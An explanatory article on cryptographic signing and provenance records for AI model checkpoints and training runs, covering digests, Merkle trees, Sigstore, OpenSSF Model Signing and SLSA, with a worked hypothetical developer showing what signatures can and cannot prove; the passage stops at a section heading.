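# Signed provenance records for AI training runs and model checkpoints

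## What a signed record about a model says and what it cannot show

A signed provenance record is a file that accompanies an AI model and states which organisation trained it, on which data, with which code and, in some cases, how it scored on tests. The developer, meaning the organisation that trains the model and releases or deploys it, usually writes the record, signs it with a cryptographic key and publishes it next to the model without changing the model's own files. Software firms have long signed their programs in much the same way, so that a customer's computer can tell a genuine update from a forgery. Model developers adopted the practice later, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) reports that they still rarely bind their claims about data, code and build environment to the models described.

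People want signed records because a downloaded model is a very large collection of numbers, and they cannot read the training data from it. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, recommends that producers make signed claims about their models because users often have no easy way to inspect the data or the training process.

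A signature shows who made a statement and whether anyone has altered the statement or the model since, but not whether the statement is true. This limit matters most when the developer is the signer, because the developer knows more about the training run than anyone else and has the most to gain from a flattering account of it.

### Digests and Merkle trees

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, saved during training or at the end of it. It is stored as ordinary files, and a record must first identify those files unambiguously. File names are not enough, because anyone can rename a file.

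A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The SHA-256 digest of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice the digest identifies a file's exact bytes.

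A developer can also publish a file's digest while keeping the file secret. This is called a commitment, and it fixes the data at a point in time without revealing them. If outsiders might guess the content, the developer mixes in a random number (a nonce) before hashing, because otherwise anyone could hash a guess and compare. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a way to value training data, relies on the nonce to hide the data and on the difficulty of finding a second file with the same digest to stop the developer from later substituting different data.

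With a single digest over a whole training set, a verifier (anyone who checks a record, such as a user, customer, auditor or regulator) would need every document in the set to check that one of them is included. A Merkle tree solves this. For four documents, the developer computes a digest of each, hashes the first two digests together, hashes the last two together, and then hashes those two results into one value, the root. To prove that document 3 is in the set, the developer provides the document, the digest of document 4 and the combined digest of documents 1 and 2. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the published one.

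*PrivaDE* (2025), a protocol for data marketplaces, gives the construction exactly. For a document $m_i$ in position $i$ the bottom-level digest is

$$\ell_i = H(\text{leaf} \,\|\, i \,\|\, m_i),$$

where $\|$ means "joined end to end", and each digest further up is $H(\text{node} \,\|\, v_L \,\|\, v_R)$, computed from its left and right neighbours below. The words "leaf" and "node" go into the hash so that nobody can pass off an inner digest as a document, and the position goes in so that nobody can shuffle the documents. A proof for one document among $n$ takes $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ digests. With 15 million documents, $2^{23}$ (about 8.4 million) is too small and $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) is enough, so the proof takes 24 digests, or 768 bytes.

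*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the idea to a training pipeline for audio. Each bottom-level digest covers a sample's identifier, its label and the digests of its files, so changing one label changes the root and invalidates its signature. The trainer checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. This is a good defence for a trainer against tampering by someone else.

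A signed record does not protect against a dishonest trainer, who can hash one dataset and train on another. The root binds the trainer only to the dataset that was hashed, so *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* claims too much when it concludes that the root "cryptographically binds the trainer to the exact dataset used". The paper elsewhere describes its method as securing the integrity of the record without proving that the training computation was correct. An inclusion proof can show that a document is in the committed set, but it cannot show that a document is absent.

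### Signatures, certificates, logs and enclaves

A digest doesn't protect a file if an attacker can replace both, so the developer also needs a digital signature. The signer holds a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a statement. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that statement, byte for byte, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

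A public key is only a long number, so a verifier needs a certificate to learn whose it is. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person, company or account. Traditionally, signers kept one key for years. CoSAI notes that such keys can leak and let an attacker sign malicious files, and it describes short-lived certificates as an emerging standard.

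Sigstore is an open-source signing project that uses short-lived certificates. Its *Threat Model* gives an example in which Alice signs a file that Bob wants to use. Alice logs in to an account with an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and receives a token. She sends the token and a new public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token, issues a certificate containing her identity and records it in a public log. Alice then signs the file and sends the signature and certificate to a second log, which returns a signed timestamp. Bob must already know that Alice is the right person to sign the file. He checks that the certificate came from Sigstore's authority, contains Alice's identity and appears in the public log. He also checks that the signature matches the file and that the timestamp falls within the certificate's validity period.

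According to Sigstore, the signature guarantees that the signer logged in with that identity at that time. It does not guarantee that the signer was the account's rightful owner, that the signer should have signed this file, or that the file is any good. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that the certificate authority accepts a valid login token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that the person owns the identity. Somebody who steals Alice's account can therefore sign as Alice.

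The public logs exist partly so that Alice can find out. A transparency log is a record that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or alter an entry without detection. A common design keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, so that anyone who saved an earlier root can ask for proof that the later tree still contains everything the earlier one did. The internet standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, June 2026) sets three requirements for the log's data structure: nobody may modify, delete or reorder entries, everyone with access must see the same sequence, and the log must hold enough information for an authorised outsider to repeat the checks that the operator made at registration. A signer who registers a statement receives a receipt containing an inclusion proof. The standard's example has a log of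 eight entries and a proof of three digests, which matches the formula above.

Those registration checks cover the signature, the signer's identity and any admission rules the operator has set. The standard treats the statement's content as opaque to the log, and a signer may encrypt it or register only its digest if the content is large or sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues write, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." Accountability here is fairly narrow in that a developer that registers a false statement cannot later deny having made it or quietly replace it. The developer can register a correction, but both versions stay visible.

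In the records described so far, a person or an organisation chooses what to sign. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, removes part of that choice. It is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. The processor computes a digest of the code it loads there, called a measurement, and signs a report of it with a key that the owner cannot extract. The verifier learns from the report which program ran. If that program also hashes its inputs and outputs, the verifier can learn which bytes went in and which came out. Engineers can use this method to record a stage of training. But no processor can check whether a file labelled "licensed news text" contains licensed news text.

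(The word "attestation" causes some confusion at this point. Birkholz and colleagues quote a definition from the US standards agency NIST that covers only the hardware case, a signature over measurements that hardware stores securely. In work on supply chains an attestation is any signed statement that names an artifact by its digest and claims something about it, whoever the signer is. The wider sense is the useful one for models.)

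### An attestation built by hand

Suppose a developer called Osier wants to release a checkpoint, Osier-1, with three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes. Osier computes a SHA-256 digest of each file, puts the three digests in one list and signs the list. CoSAI advises against signing each file separately, because users would then have to collect several signatures and the files could get out of sync.

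A suitable format comes from in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, part of an open framework for signed statements about how software came to be; OpenSSF Model Signing, a format for signing a model's files, builds on it too. Osier's statement looks like this, with invented digests and some values in shortened form:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "weights.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c...41d7"}},
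    {"name": "config.json",         "digest": {"sha256": "03be...a85c"}},
    {"name": "tokenizer.json",      "digest": {"sha256": "c761...1e90"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:training-record",
  "predicate": {
    "developer": "Osier",
    "startingWeights": "none (random numbers)",
    "datasets": [
      {"name": "web-text", "documents": 15000000, "merkleRoot": "e84a...7b32"},
      {"name": "code",     "documents": 2000000,  "merkleRoot": "5d10...c6f9"}
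    ],
    "trainingCode": "7ac4...20be",
    "evaluations": {"school mathematics": "71%"}
  }
}
```

The subject is the artifact the statement is about, here the three files. Software that follows in-toto matches subjects purely by digest, and the names are optional. The predicate is what Osier claims about the subject, and the verifier's software uses the predicate type to determine how to interpret it. Most of the fields here follow the list of training claims in Tan and colleagues. Their fuller list also includes the software environment, the training settings and random seeds, the type of accelerator chip, the start and end times of the run and a checksum of its logs.

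Osier now signs the exact bytes of the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a small fourth file, next to the other three. CoSAI prefers this kind of signature, called a detached signature, because embedding signatures in model files would mean adapting an ever-growing number of formats.

A detached record does not change the model, and anyone can delete the record and keep the model. A watermark is a deliberate change to the model's weights or outputs that a later test can detect, so it stays with the model.

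A verifier who downloads the four files checks Osier's signature and certificate, hashes the three model files, and compares the results with the digests in the statement's subject. If an intruder at the download site changes one byte of the weights, the new digest no longer begins 9f2c, the comparison fails, and the verifier discards the file. If the intruder also writes the new digest into the statement, Osier's signature no longer matches it. The intruder could sign the altered statement with another key, but the certificate would then carry the wrong name, and a verifier who accepts only Osier's name would reject it.

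Suppose next that the files are unchanged but the predicate is false. Osier also trained on 400,000 pirated books, and it signs the statement above without mentioning them. The digests match, the signature is valid, the certificate names Osier, and the log operator issues a receipt. The verifier's software correctly reports success, because none of its checks examines the training data. The Merkle roots let Osier prove that a given web page is among the 15 million documents, but they cannot reveal the books, which are in no tree.

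### "As attested by identity A"

CoSAI acknowledges that signing a statement does not make it true. It recommends the "claimant model", in which every claim about a model ends with "as attested by identity A". The user first decides whether to trust A, then checks the signature, and only then believes the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts A less from then on.

CoSAI sorts the claims into three kinds. An integrity claim ties a model to a digest, as Osier's subject does. A provenance claim is that the developer generated model X "by following process P with inputs I", which covers the datasets, training code and starting weights in Osier's predicate. A generic property claim is that model X has some property, such as the 71% in mathematics. The first two are familiar from ordinary software. CoSAI adds the third because machine-learning systems are so complex that users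 also need help understanding how they behave.

The model is cheap to operate, and CoSAI considers it an advantage that the model requires no strong formal systems. But nobody can penalize a false claim until someone knows it is false, and the older version of the model is more demanding on this point. That version, the *Claimant Model* from Trillian (open-source software for running transparency logs), has four roles. A claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a claim verifier can establish whether it is true, and an arbiter acts on false claims. The *Claimant Model* also requires that claims be falsifiable and that a reader can derive the claim from the signed statement alone. Someone who only checks Osier's signature is a believer in this scheme, and a claim verifier has the much harder job of establishing whether the claim is true.

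Trillian's example is the certificate authority, which should certify a website's key only when the domain's owner asks for it. Only the owner can say whether they asked. Engineers built public logs of certificates so that domain owners could find the ones issued in their names. Training data have no obvious counterpart to the domain owner. A publisher knows whether it licensed its books to Osier, but not whether Osier trained on them.

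Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* uses the example of a fictional phone maker that logs each software update, and splits the logged claim into parts. Anyone can check that a version number occurs only once. An outside security company can look for malware. Only the phone maker's own security team can tell whether a given digest belongs to a genuine release. Relying on that team works in this example because the threat is a thief who has the phone maker's key, and the team wants to catch the thief. A claim such as "we trained on these two datasets" must also be checked by the claimant's own staff, but they may have every reason to keep quiet if it is false.

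The test gives uneven results for Osier-1. Anyone with the three files can check the digests, and anyone who can run the model on the same mathematics test can check the 71% score, at least if the weights and the test are public. Only Osier, and perhaps whoever rented it the machines, could see directly which datasets were used. Outsiders depend on leaks, lawsuits or traces in the model itself. CoSAI's remedy therefore works better for claims that users could have checked anyway than for the provenance claims they most need to take on trust. It also assumes that users who lose faith in a developer can switch to another.

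### Five ways the record for Osier-1 can fail

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) covers signed logs of AI coding agents, but its account of what a signature establishes applies equally to signed records about models. A signature shows that a particular signer produced a payload and that the payload has not changed since. It does not show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the claims in the payload are true. In four of the five failures below, the developer misleads the verifier, deliberately or carelessly, by omitting relevant facts or making false claims.

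1. An outsider swaps a file after signing. This is the attack with the altered byte, and the signature catches it, provided that the verifier bothers to check and insists on Osier's name. An intruder might instead add a fourth model file that the signed list does not mention. CoSAI suggests that the sites that host models could reject such extras.

2. The developer leaves a dataset out of the record. The pirated books are an example. There is a further catch: the statement lists two datasets and nowhere says that the list is complete. Unless the definition of the predicate type requires a complete list, Osier has been silent about the books without having signed anything false, and there is no false claim for anyone to punish.

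3. The evaluated checkpoint is not the released one. Osier tests a checkpoint, trains it for another week, releases the result and signs the old score against the new digests. CoSAI sees a related danger, that an insider tampers with the model between the end of training and publication, and recommends an attestation at each point. That allows a verifier to compare digests. If a testing laboratory signed its own attestation with the tested files as subject, the mismatch would be plain. A bare "71%" in Osier's predicate carries no trace of the files that earned it.

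4. A bad evaluation result is left out. Osier also ran a test of whether the model helps people to write malware, did not like the answer, and published the mathematics score alone. Kainan and Hershman point out that the signed envelope does not prevent deletion. A strict recipient can deal with a record that is missing altogether: the admission check that Tan and colleagues propose puts a model into quarantine when the supporting evidence is insufficient. To notice a missing line inside a valid record, the recipient needs a rule, set in advance, about which results the record must contain.

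5. An earlier training stage is left out. The predicate gives random numbers as the starting point, whereas Osier really began with weights that another developer had released and trained them further. Comparing digests is useless here, because any further training changes the weights file and the new digest bears no recognisable relation to the old one. CoSAI would have anyone who modifies a model add a new signature that extends the chain back to the original, and a developer that wants to hide the original will not add it. Both developers' signatures remain perfectly valid, each over its own files.

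## OpenSSF Model Signing: the developer signs the files it releases

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) covers the list of files and their digests, the simplest part of the record that Osier wrote by hand. It consists of a file format and a free software library. Both come from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), where Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer led the early work.

In *Signing the Future* (2026), an OpenSSF interview, project lead Mihai Maruseac gives two examples of the attacks he wants to stop. In the first, several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, offered malicious models under the name of Meta's Llama. Security researchers had uploaded them to show that a model's name doesn't prove who made it. In the second, interns sabotaged a fellow intern's training job by corrupting a saved checkpoint. OMS works best when the developer is the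 victim, as in both of these examples.

### From a folder of files to model.sig

Osier keeps its three files in one folder and runs a single command on it. The library hashes each file separately and lists the paths and digests. Separate hashes let a machine process several files at once, and they let a user who needs only one version of the weights check that version alone. CoSAI explains that one hash over everything is enough for a small model. The library can also split very large files into portions and hash each one.

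The library then puts the list into a fixed order and spelling, so that the same files always produce the same bytes, and writes it into an in-toto statement. It signs the statement and puts statement and signature into an envelope format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope). As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, the envelope avoids having one file for the list and another for the signature. The outermost layer is a Sigstore bundle, which adds the material a verifier needs to check the signature. The library saves the result beside the model, by default as `model.sig`:

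```
model.sig (Sigstore bundle)
    verification material: a public key, or certificates,
                           or a certificate and a log entry
    DSSE envelope
        signature
        in-toto statement
            files and digests
            predicate type: model signature, version 1.0
```

With the default Sigstore method, the commands for signing and checking look like this:

```
model_signing sign osier-1

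model_signing verify osier-1 --signature model.sig
    --identity "releases@osier.example"
    --identity_provider "<the login service Osier used>"
```

The verifier has to supply the identity because verification has no sensible default, according to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the library's October release. The library checks the signature first, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the signed list. Red Hat demonstrated this on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2. Verification succeeded at first, then failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after the tester deleted the configuration file.

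The comparison also detects an extra file that an intruder might add to Osier's folder, because the file would be on disk but not in the signed list. Sigstore's *Releases*, the library's change log, records a new option in version 1.1.0 that lets users turn this protection off by ignoring unsigned files. It also records a worse problem in version 1.0. When verification failed, the command-line program still reported that it had passed and returned the code for success. An automated pipeline that relied on this code would have accepted an altered model. The developers fixed the bug in version 1.0.1.

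### One digest for the whole model

CoSAI chose a detached signature because of the growing number of model formats. A detached signature also lets users verify a model without modifying or repackaging it, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A signature inside the weights file would change that file's digest, so adding a second signature would alter the data the first one covered.

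Signing each file separately would avoid this, but Red Hat objects that someone could then combine, say, Osier's current weights with last year's tokenizer, and both signatures would pass. A signature over the whole list prevents such mixing.

The library can reduce a model's long list of digests to one root digest, which is easier to refer to. CoSAI suggests that other documents use this root digest to name the whole model. *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, by Red Hat contributor ralphbean, illustrates this with a hypothetical model. The developer signs the files and adds an inventory of components and a build record. A model hub signs what it received. A customer's security team adds the result of its checks, and its quality team adds test scores. The production server checks for both teams' signatures before it loads the model. All of these statements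 use the same root digest as their subject, so the signers do not have to coordinate or change the model.

Osier could make its own signature also cover these other statements. ralphbean argues against this in a companion proposal, *OMS model signature and other attestations*, because if all the statements were in one growing file, any addition would break the original signature. But if the statements are kept separate, anyone who passes the model on can remove one without affecting the model's signature. ralphbean says customers should therefore decide which attestations they need, and from whom, and reject a model that lacks them. This works only for tests that customers know to ask for, so it does not help with a test that only Osier knows it ran.

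### Keys, certificates and logins

OMS lets the developer choose how to sign. With a bare key, Osier generates a key pair and gives users the public key by a separate route, such as its website. With a company certificate, an authority that the user already trusts confirms that the key is Osier's. Osier can also sign its own certificate, but then the user has to trust the route the certificate came by, as with a bare key. Since version 1.1.0, the private key can stay on a hardware device, which makes it harder to steal. With Sigstore, Osier signs as Alice did, through a login, a short-lived certificate and an entry in a public log.

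| Method | What the verifier must already know | What a thief needs | Entry in a public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | Osier's public key | The private key | No |
| Company certificate | The authority's certificate and Osier's name | The private key | No |
| Sigstore | Osier's login name and login service | Access to Osier's account | Yes |

Maruseac recommends Sigstore because signers who use it have no long-lived keys to protect or revoke. He describes the older methods as a stopgap for organisations that have not adopted Sigstore or do not want to replace their existing signing system.

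The Sigstore identity can also belong to an automated process. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training workflow request the certificate and sign the model as soon as training ends. The proof that the signature is in the log is then distributed with the model, so users can check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

The log mainly helps an honest developer detect misuse of its signing identity. If an employee uses Osier's release account to sign a tampered model, the signature is valid, but the log now contains an entry that Osier's release team did not make. The insider can still release models in the company's name until somebody notices, so Sigstore's claim that the log prevents this is too strong. Sigstore tells signers in its documentation to monitor the log for their identity, but in October 2025 the project was still developing the tool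 for this.

Google (2025) similarly claims that the public log rules out "split-view" attacks, so every user gets exactly the same model. But a developer could still sign two versions and send one to most customers and the other to a regulator. The log would make this deception much harder to hide, because it would contain both signatures and an outsider could find them.

The log limits what a dishonest developer can later claim about its own signatures. With a bare key, Osier could sign a statement today and date it last year, but the public log adds its own timestamp, which Osier cannot change. Osier also cannot plausibly deny a signature that it left in the log for a year without complaint, although it could try to blame a stolen account. However, the timestamp does not show when Osier trained the model, and the signed statement contains only file names and digests.

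A developer can also avoid the log by signing with a bare key, or run a private Sigstore service, which version 1.1.0 supports. A private service suits a company that wants to check models internally, but outsiders gain little from a log that the developer runs and they cannot see.

### Adoption up to the middle of 2026

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the library on 4 April 2025 and presented it as a first step towards signing datasets and other records. The separate format specification followed on 25 June so that programmers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

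CoSAI reports that every NVIDIA model published in NGC, the company's online catalogue, has carried an OMS signature since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to do this. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* dates NGC's model signing to July 2025 instead. HiddenLayer says the signing covers all NVIDIA-published models, which would leave out models that other companies offer through the same catalogue. Some early users had put signatures in a trial format into production, and the project had to restore support for those signatures after version 1.0 broke compatibility.

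According to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), IBM and Cohere adopted model signing during the previous quarter. Maruseac describes an integration with Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models, in which the upload software creates the signature and Kaggle's servers check it. This is convenient for users, but a signature made at upload cannot reveal earlier tampering by insiders, which CoSAI warns about.

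Hugging Face had no feature for signing uploaded models in late 2025, when ralphbean listed one among the project's hopes. In July 2026, Maruseac still said that model hubs, training frameworks such as PyTorch, and download tools such as Ollama needed to adopt signing. He now works on security at OpenAI, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee, but this doesn't mean that either company signs the models it deploys. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) declared that the question was no longer whether to implement model signing but how quickly organisations could adopt it, and the evidence so far suggests that adoption has been rather slow.

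### The missing fields for training data

Osier's handmade statement named two datasets, the training code and a test score. The released OMS software includes none of these. In June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed an optional section for custom fields as "future support coming", and said that OpenSSF and CoSAI were working to add training data sources, hardware and compliance information. Four months later, the documentation for version 1.1.1 still described model card information (the developer's summary of a model's purpose, tests and limits) as an idea for the future. The change log up to that version contains no such field.

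The plan has since changed. In the companion proposal, ralphbean argues that the OMS predicate should not grow where a separate attestation can hold the information better. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing a version 2 that would collect many signed statements about a model in a single file, such as test results or a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another. The existing format allows one predicate per file, so a model with a long history could have a few files of weights and tens of files of attestations.

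Neither version 2 nor version 1.2, which Maruseac expected "soon", had shipped by then. The first proposal for the combined file puts each signed statement on its own line, and Maruseac acknowledged that somebody could delete a line. A contributor, ralphbean, proposed code for adding statements to such a file in *Implement append functionality for claims.jsonl attestations*, but closed that proposal in April 2026 to move the work into another one.

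CoSAI describes the larger ambition as three maturity levels.

1. At the first level, basic artifact integrity, an organisation treats the model as an opaque file and ties its content to the identity of its creator.
2. The second level adds signature chaining and lineage. Signed links connect the model to the models and other components it depends on.
3. At the third level, the developer signs structured statements about how it made the model, the model's properties and its compliance status, and the customer's software applies rules to them automatically.

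The library alone provides the first level. CoSAI expects organisations at different levels to work together for some time, so software that checks for a full history must also handle suppliers that provide only a basic signature. The levels rank how much a developer states and how well machines can process it, so a developer that lies consistently could still reach the third level.

### The cost of hashing a large model

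CoSAI wants users to verify a model after downloading it and again just before loading it. The second check could be slow for large models, because the computer has to read and hash every byte each time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) tries to make the check fast enough to run at every load. One reason it gives is that an insider could alter a model already in storage, and it cites an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance.

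GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up 8.6 gigabytes in tests. An ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the hash function. At that speed, a one-terabyte model would take about 50 minutes. Hashing takes this long because the usual method needs the result for each block of data before it can process the next.

Sentry uses the graphics processor (GPU) that is going to run the model anyway. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of threads hash separate blocks at the same time. The GPU then combines the digests in pairs, as in the Merkle tree above, until one remains. One difficulty is that software such as PyTorch scatters a model's layers across the GPU's memory. Gan and Ghodsi tried three ways round this:

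- copying all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory before hashing, which took another 8.6 gigabytes for GPT2-XL;
- hashing each layer separately, which also gives a digest per layer and took 54 megabytes;
- leaving the layers where they are and using a table of their addresses, which also took 54 megabytes and was usually the fastest.

With the address table, Sentry ran 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3 hashing. With SHA-256, which most model signatures use, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Signing the finished payload took about 9 milliseconds.

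For datasets Sentry uses a different construction, a lattice hash. It adds up the digests of the individual items:

$$\mathrm{LtHash}(M_1, \dots, M_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q.$$

A sum is the same in any order, so the trainer can shuffle the data and update a running total as each batch reaches the GPU. If there are several suppliers, Sentry keeps a separate total for each and compares it at the end with the digest that the supplier signed. In a test on 50,000 small images in batches of 32, authentication took 13% of the data preparation time on the GPU, compared with 41% on the CPU.

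These measurements probably overstate the GPU's advantage a little, because they compare it with plain sequential hashing, whereas the OMS library can hash files, and portions of files, in parallel. The tests also stop at 8.6 gigabytes on a card with 48 gigabytes of memory, so they do not cover models spread over many GPUs. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware. Still, slow hashing is unlikely to be the reason developers don't sign. OpenSSF has since set up a group on GPU-based integrity with Intel and Purdue University, where Gan and Ghodsi work.

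Sentry assumes that the signer and the verifier are honest and uncompromised. If they are, the running total is useful because it covers the data that the trainer's program loaded, but a dishonest trainer could run a different program.

### Osier's five failures again

A signature on the released files lets users detect the first failure, in which an outsider swaps a file after signing. It would also have let users detect the fake Llama models, if Meta had signed the genuine ones and users had checked that the signer was Meta.

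The pirated books and the bad malware result that Osier withheld stay hidden, because `model.sig` contains neither a list of datasets nor the malware result. It is accurate whatever Osier trained on and whatever the result was. In the handmade record, Osier at least gave an incomplete list of datasets, which a critic could compare with later evidence.

Signing helps the customer detect that the test score came from an earlier checkpoint only if an outside laboratory ran the test and signed the result. The customer then just needs to compare two root digests. If Osier ran the test, only Osier knows which files it used.

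The hidden starting model is a harder case for signing. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, because if developer B signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as B's. Osier did the opposite and passed off another developer's model as its own. If it had copied the weights unchanged, the digests would have matched the other developer's signed files, and an earlier log entry would have shown who signed them first. Further training changes the digests so that they no longer match, and Osier can replace the old signature file with its own.

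### Models that users never download

The checks described so far require the verifier to have the files. Many of the most capable models are available only through a website or a programming interface (API), where users send text to the developer's computers and receive text back, so they have no file to hash. The developer can sign the weights for its own staff, or publish the root digest as a commitment that an auditor with access can check later. But a customer can't tell from a valid signature for model X whether X wrote the answer on the screen.

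Middlemen make this worse. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of 17 unofficial services that claimed to provide access to well-known models. These services appeared in 187 research papers. Their performance differed from that of the official service by up to 47.21%, and 45.83% of the tested endpoints failed a test meant to identify the model behind them.

Guan proposes that the service sign each exchange. The customer's software asks for an attestation, and the service returns the usual answer with a signed object containing a digest of the request and one of the response. When the answer arrives in pieces, each new digest covers the next piece and the previous digest, so a middleman cannot drop or reorder pieces, or cut the answer short, without detection. If the developer is the signer, the customer learns that the developer vouches for this answer to this request.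 Guan has tested a prototype only on simulated services.

The signature still does not identify the weights, as Guan states. A developer could save money by answering with a smaller model and signing the response, and the check would pass. To rule this out, someone other than the developer would have to observe which files the server loaded, or the server's hardware would have to report them.

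## SLSA and in-toto: the training platform signs a record of the run

When a developer rents its computers, the company that owns them could act as an outside witness to training. Software firms use a similar arrangement for ordinary programs, in which a hosted service compiles a programmer's code, records what it compiled, and signs the record with its own key. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), a set of guidelines under OpenSSF, includes rules for such records. The current version, 1.2, came out in November 2025; it adds rules for managing source code and stays compatible with version 1.1 (SLSA, 2025).

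SLSA defines a "build" as any process that turns input files into output files, and the artifacts need not be software. A training run can therefore count as a build, with data and code as inputs and a checkpoint as output. So far this is mostly an analogy. The hosted platforms SLSA gives as examples are GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and Travis CI, which compile and package software.

### Who writes the record and who holds the key

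Suppose Osier rents its machines from a cloud company called Fernhill. SLSA calls Osier a tenant, meaning an untrusted user of the platform. Osier submits a job with a list of settings. Fernhill's control plane is the software that manages all customers' jobs, and no customer can change it. It reads the settings, fetches the code and other inputs, sets up a clean environment and starts Osier's program. The program then does whatever Osier wrote it to do, which may include downloading more files. When the job ends, the control plane writes and signs a provenance record.

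SLSA grades such records by how hard it is for the tenant to forge them:

| Build level | Who writes the record | Who holds the signing key | What the tenant cannot forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | Nobody | There is no record |
| 1 | The platform, perhaps incompletely | Nobody needs to sign | Nothing, since forgery is trivial |
| 2 | A hosted platform | The platform | The record after the build; during the build, forgery takes a deliberate attack |
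| 3 | A hosted platform with stronger protection | The platform, out of reach of the tenant's program | The job's settings and the platform's identity, unless the tenant finds a serious vulnerability |

Level 1 catches honest mistakes, such as releasing a program from the wrong version of the code. According to SLSA, the attack needed at Level 2 may be easy, but the level should deter people who could be fired or face legal trouble. Level 3 also requires the platform to keep jobs apart, even those from the same customer, so that they can't tamper with each other.

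Level 3's isolation requirement would change how researchers work, because the platform must not let anyone influence a running job from outside unless it records the intervention among the job's settings. If an engineer logs in mid-run and lowers the learning rate by hand, the platform has to record the change.

SLSA relies on platforms because this reduces the work of verification. Examining a platform thoroughly is slow and expensive, but customers need to do it for only a few platforms. Software can then check the thousands of records those platforms sign.

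### A training record for Osier-1

Fernhill's record of the main training run of Osier-1 might look like this. All the values are invented, and the digests of the weights, datasets and code are the same as in Osier's handmade statement.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "weights.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c...41d7"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
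  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:fernhill-training-job",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "osier/training",
        "container": "osier/trainer-4.2",
        "datasets": ["web-text", "code"],
        "startingWeights": "none",
        "learningRate": "0.0003",
        "batchSize": "1024",
        "randomSeed": "20817"
      },
      "internalParameters": {
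        "hardware": "512 NVIDIA H100 GPUs"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "training code", "digest": {"gitCommit":  "7ac4...20be"}},
        {"name": "container",     "digest": {"sha256":     "2d6f...98ab"}},
        {"name": "web-text",      "digest": {"merkleRoot": "e84a...7b32"}},
        {"name": "code",          "digest": {"merkleRoot": "5d10...c6f9"}}
      ]
    },
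    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "urn:example:fernhill-hosted-training"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "run-0417",
        "startedOn":  "2026-03-02T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-04-11T08:00:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training log", "digest": {"sha256": "aa31...04ce"}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The external parameters are the settings Osier chose when it submitted the job. Fernhill vouches that Osier entered them, and the verifier has to decide whether they are acceptable. The internal parameters are Fernhill's own settings, in this case the hardware. The resolved dependencies are the files the job used, including the container, which holds the operating system and software libraries that the training code runs on. The byproducts are files that could help a later investigation. The builder identifies the platform.

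Fernhill's signature adds most if Fernhill computed the two Merkle roots itself from the data it loaded. If it copied them from a form that Osier filled in, they remain Osier's claim. At Level 2, SLSA lets the tenant supply the list of dependencies. Level 3 is stricter about who fills in the fields, but the platform still only has to make its best effort to list all the dependencies. At both levels, the tenant's program may report the output's digest without the platform checking it.

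SLSA requires only the output's digest, the build type, the external parameters and the builder's identity, so Fernhill could omit the hardware and dates from the example and still meet Level 3. SLSA also advises platforms to keep the external parameters few and simple. Osier could move the learning rate, batch size and seed into a file beside the training code, where the code's digest would cover them. That would make automatic checking easier, but an outsider who cannot read the code would no longer see the values.

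### What the verifier compares the record with

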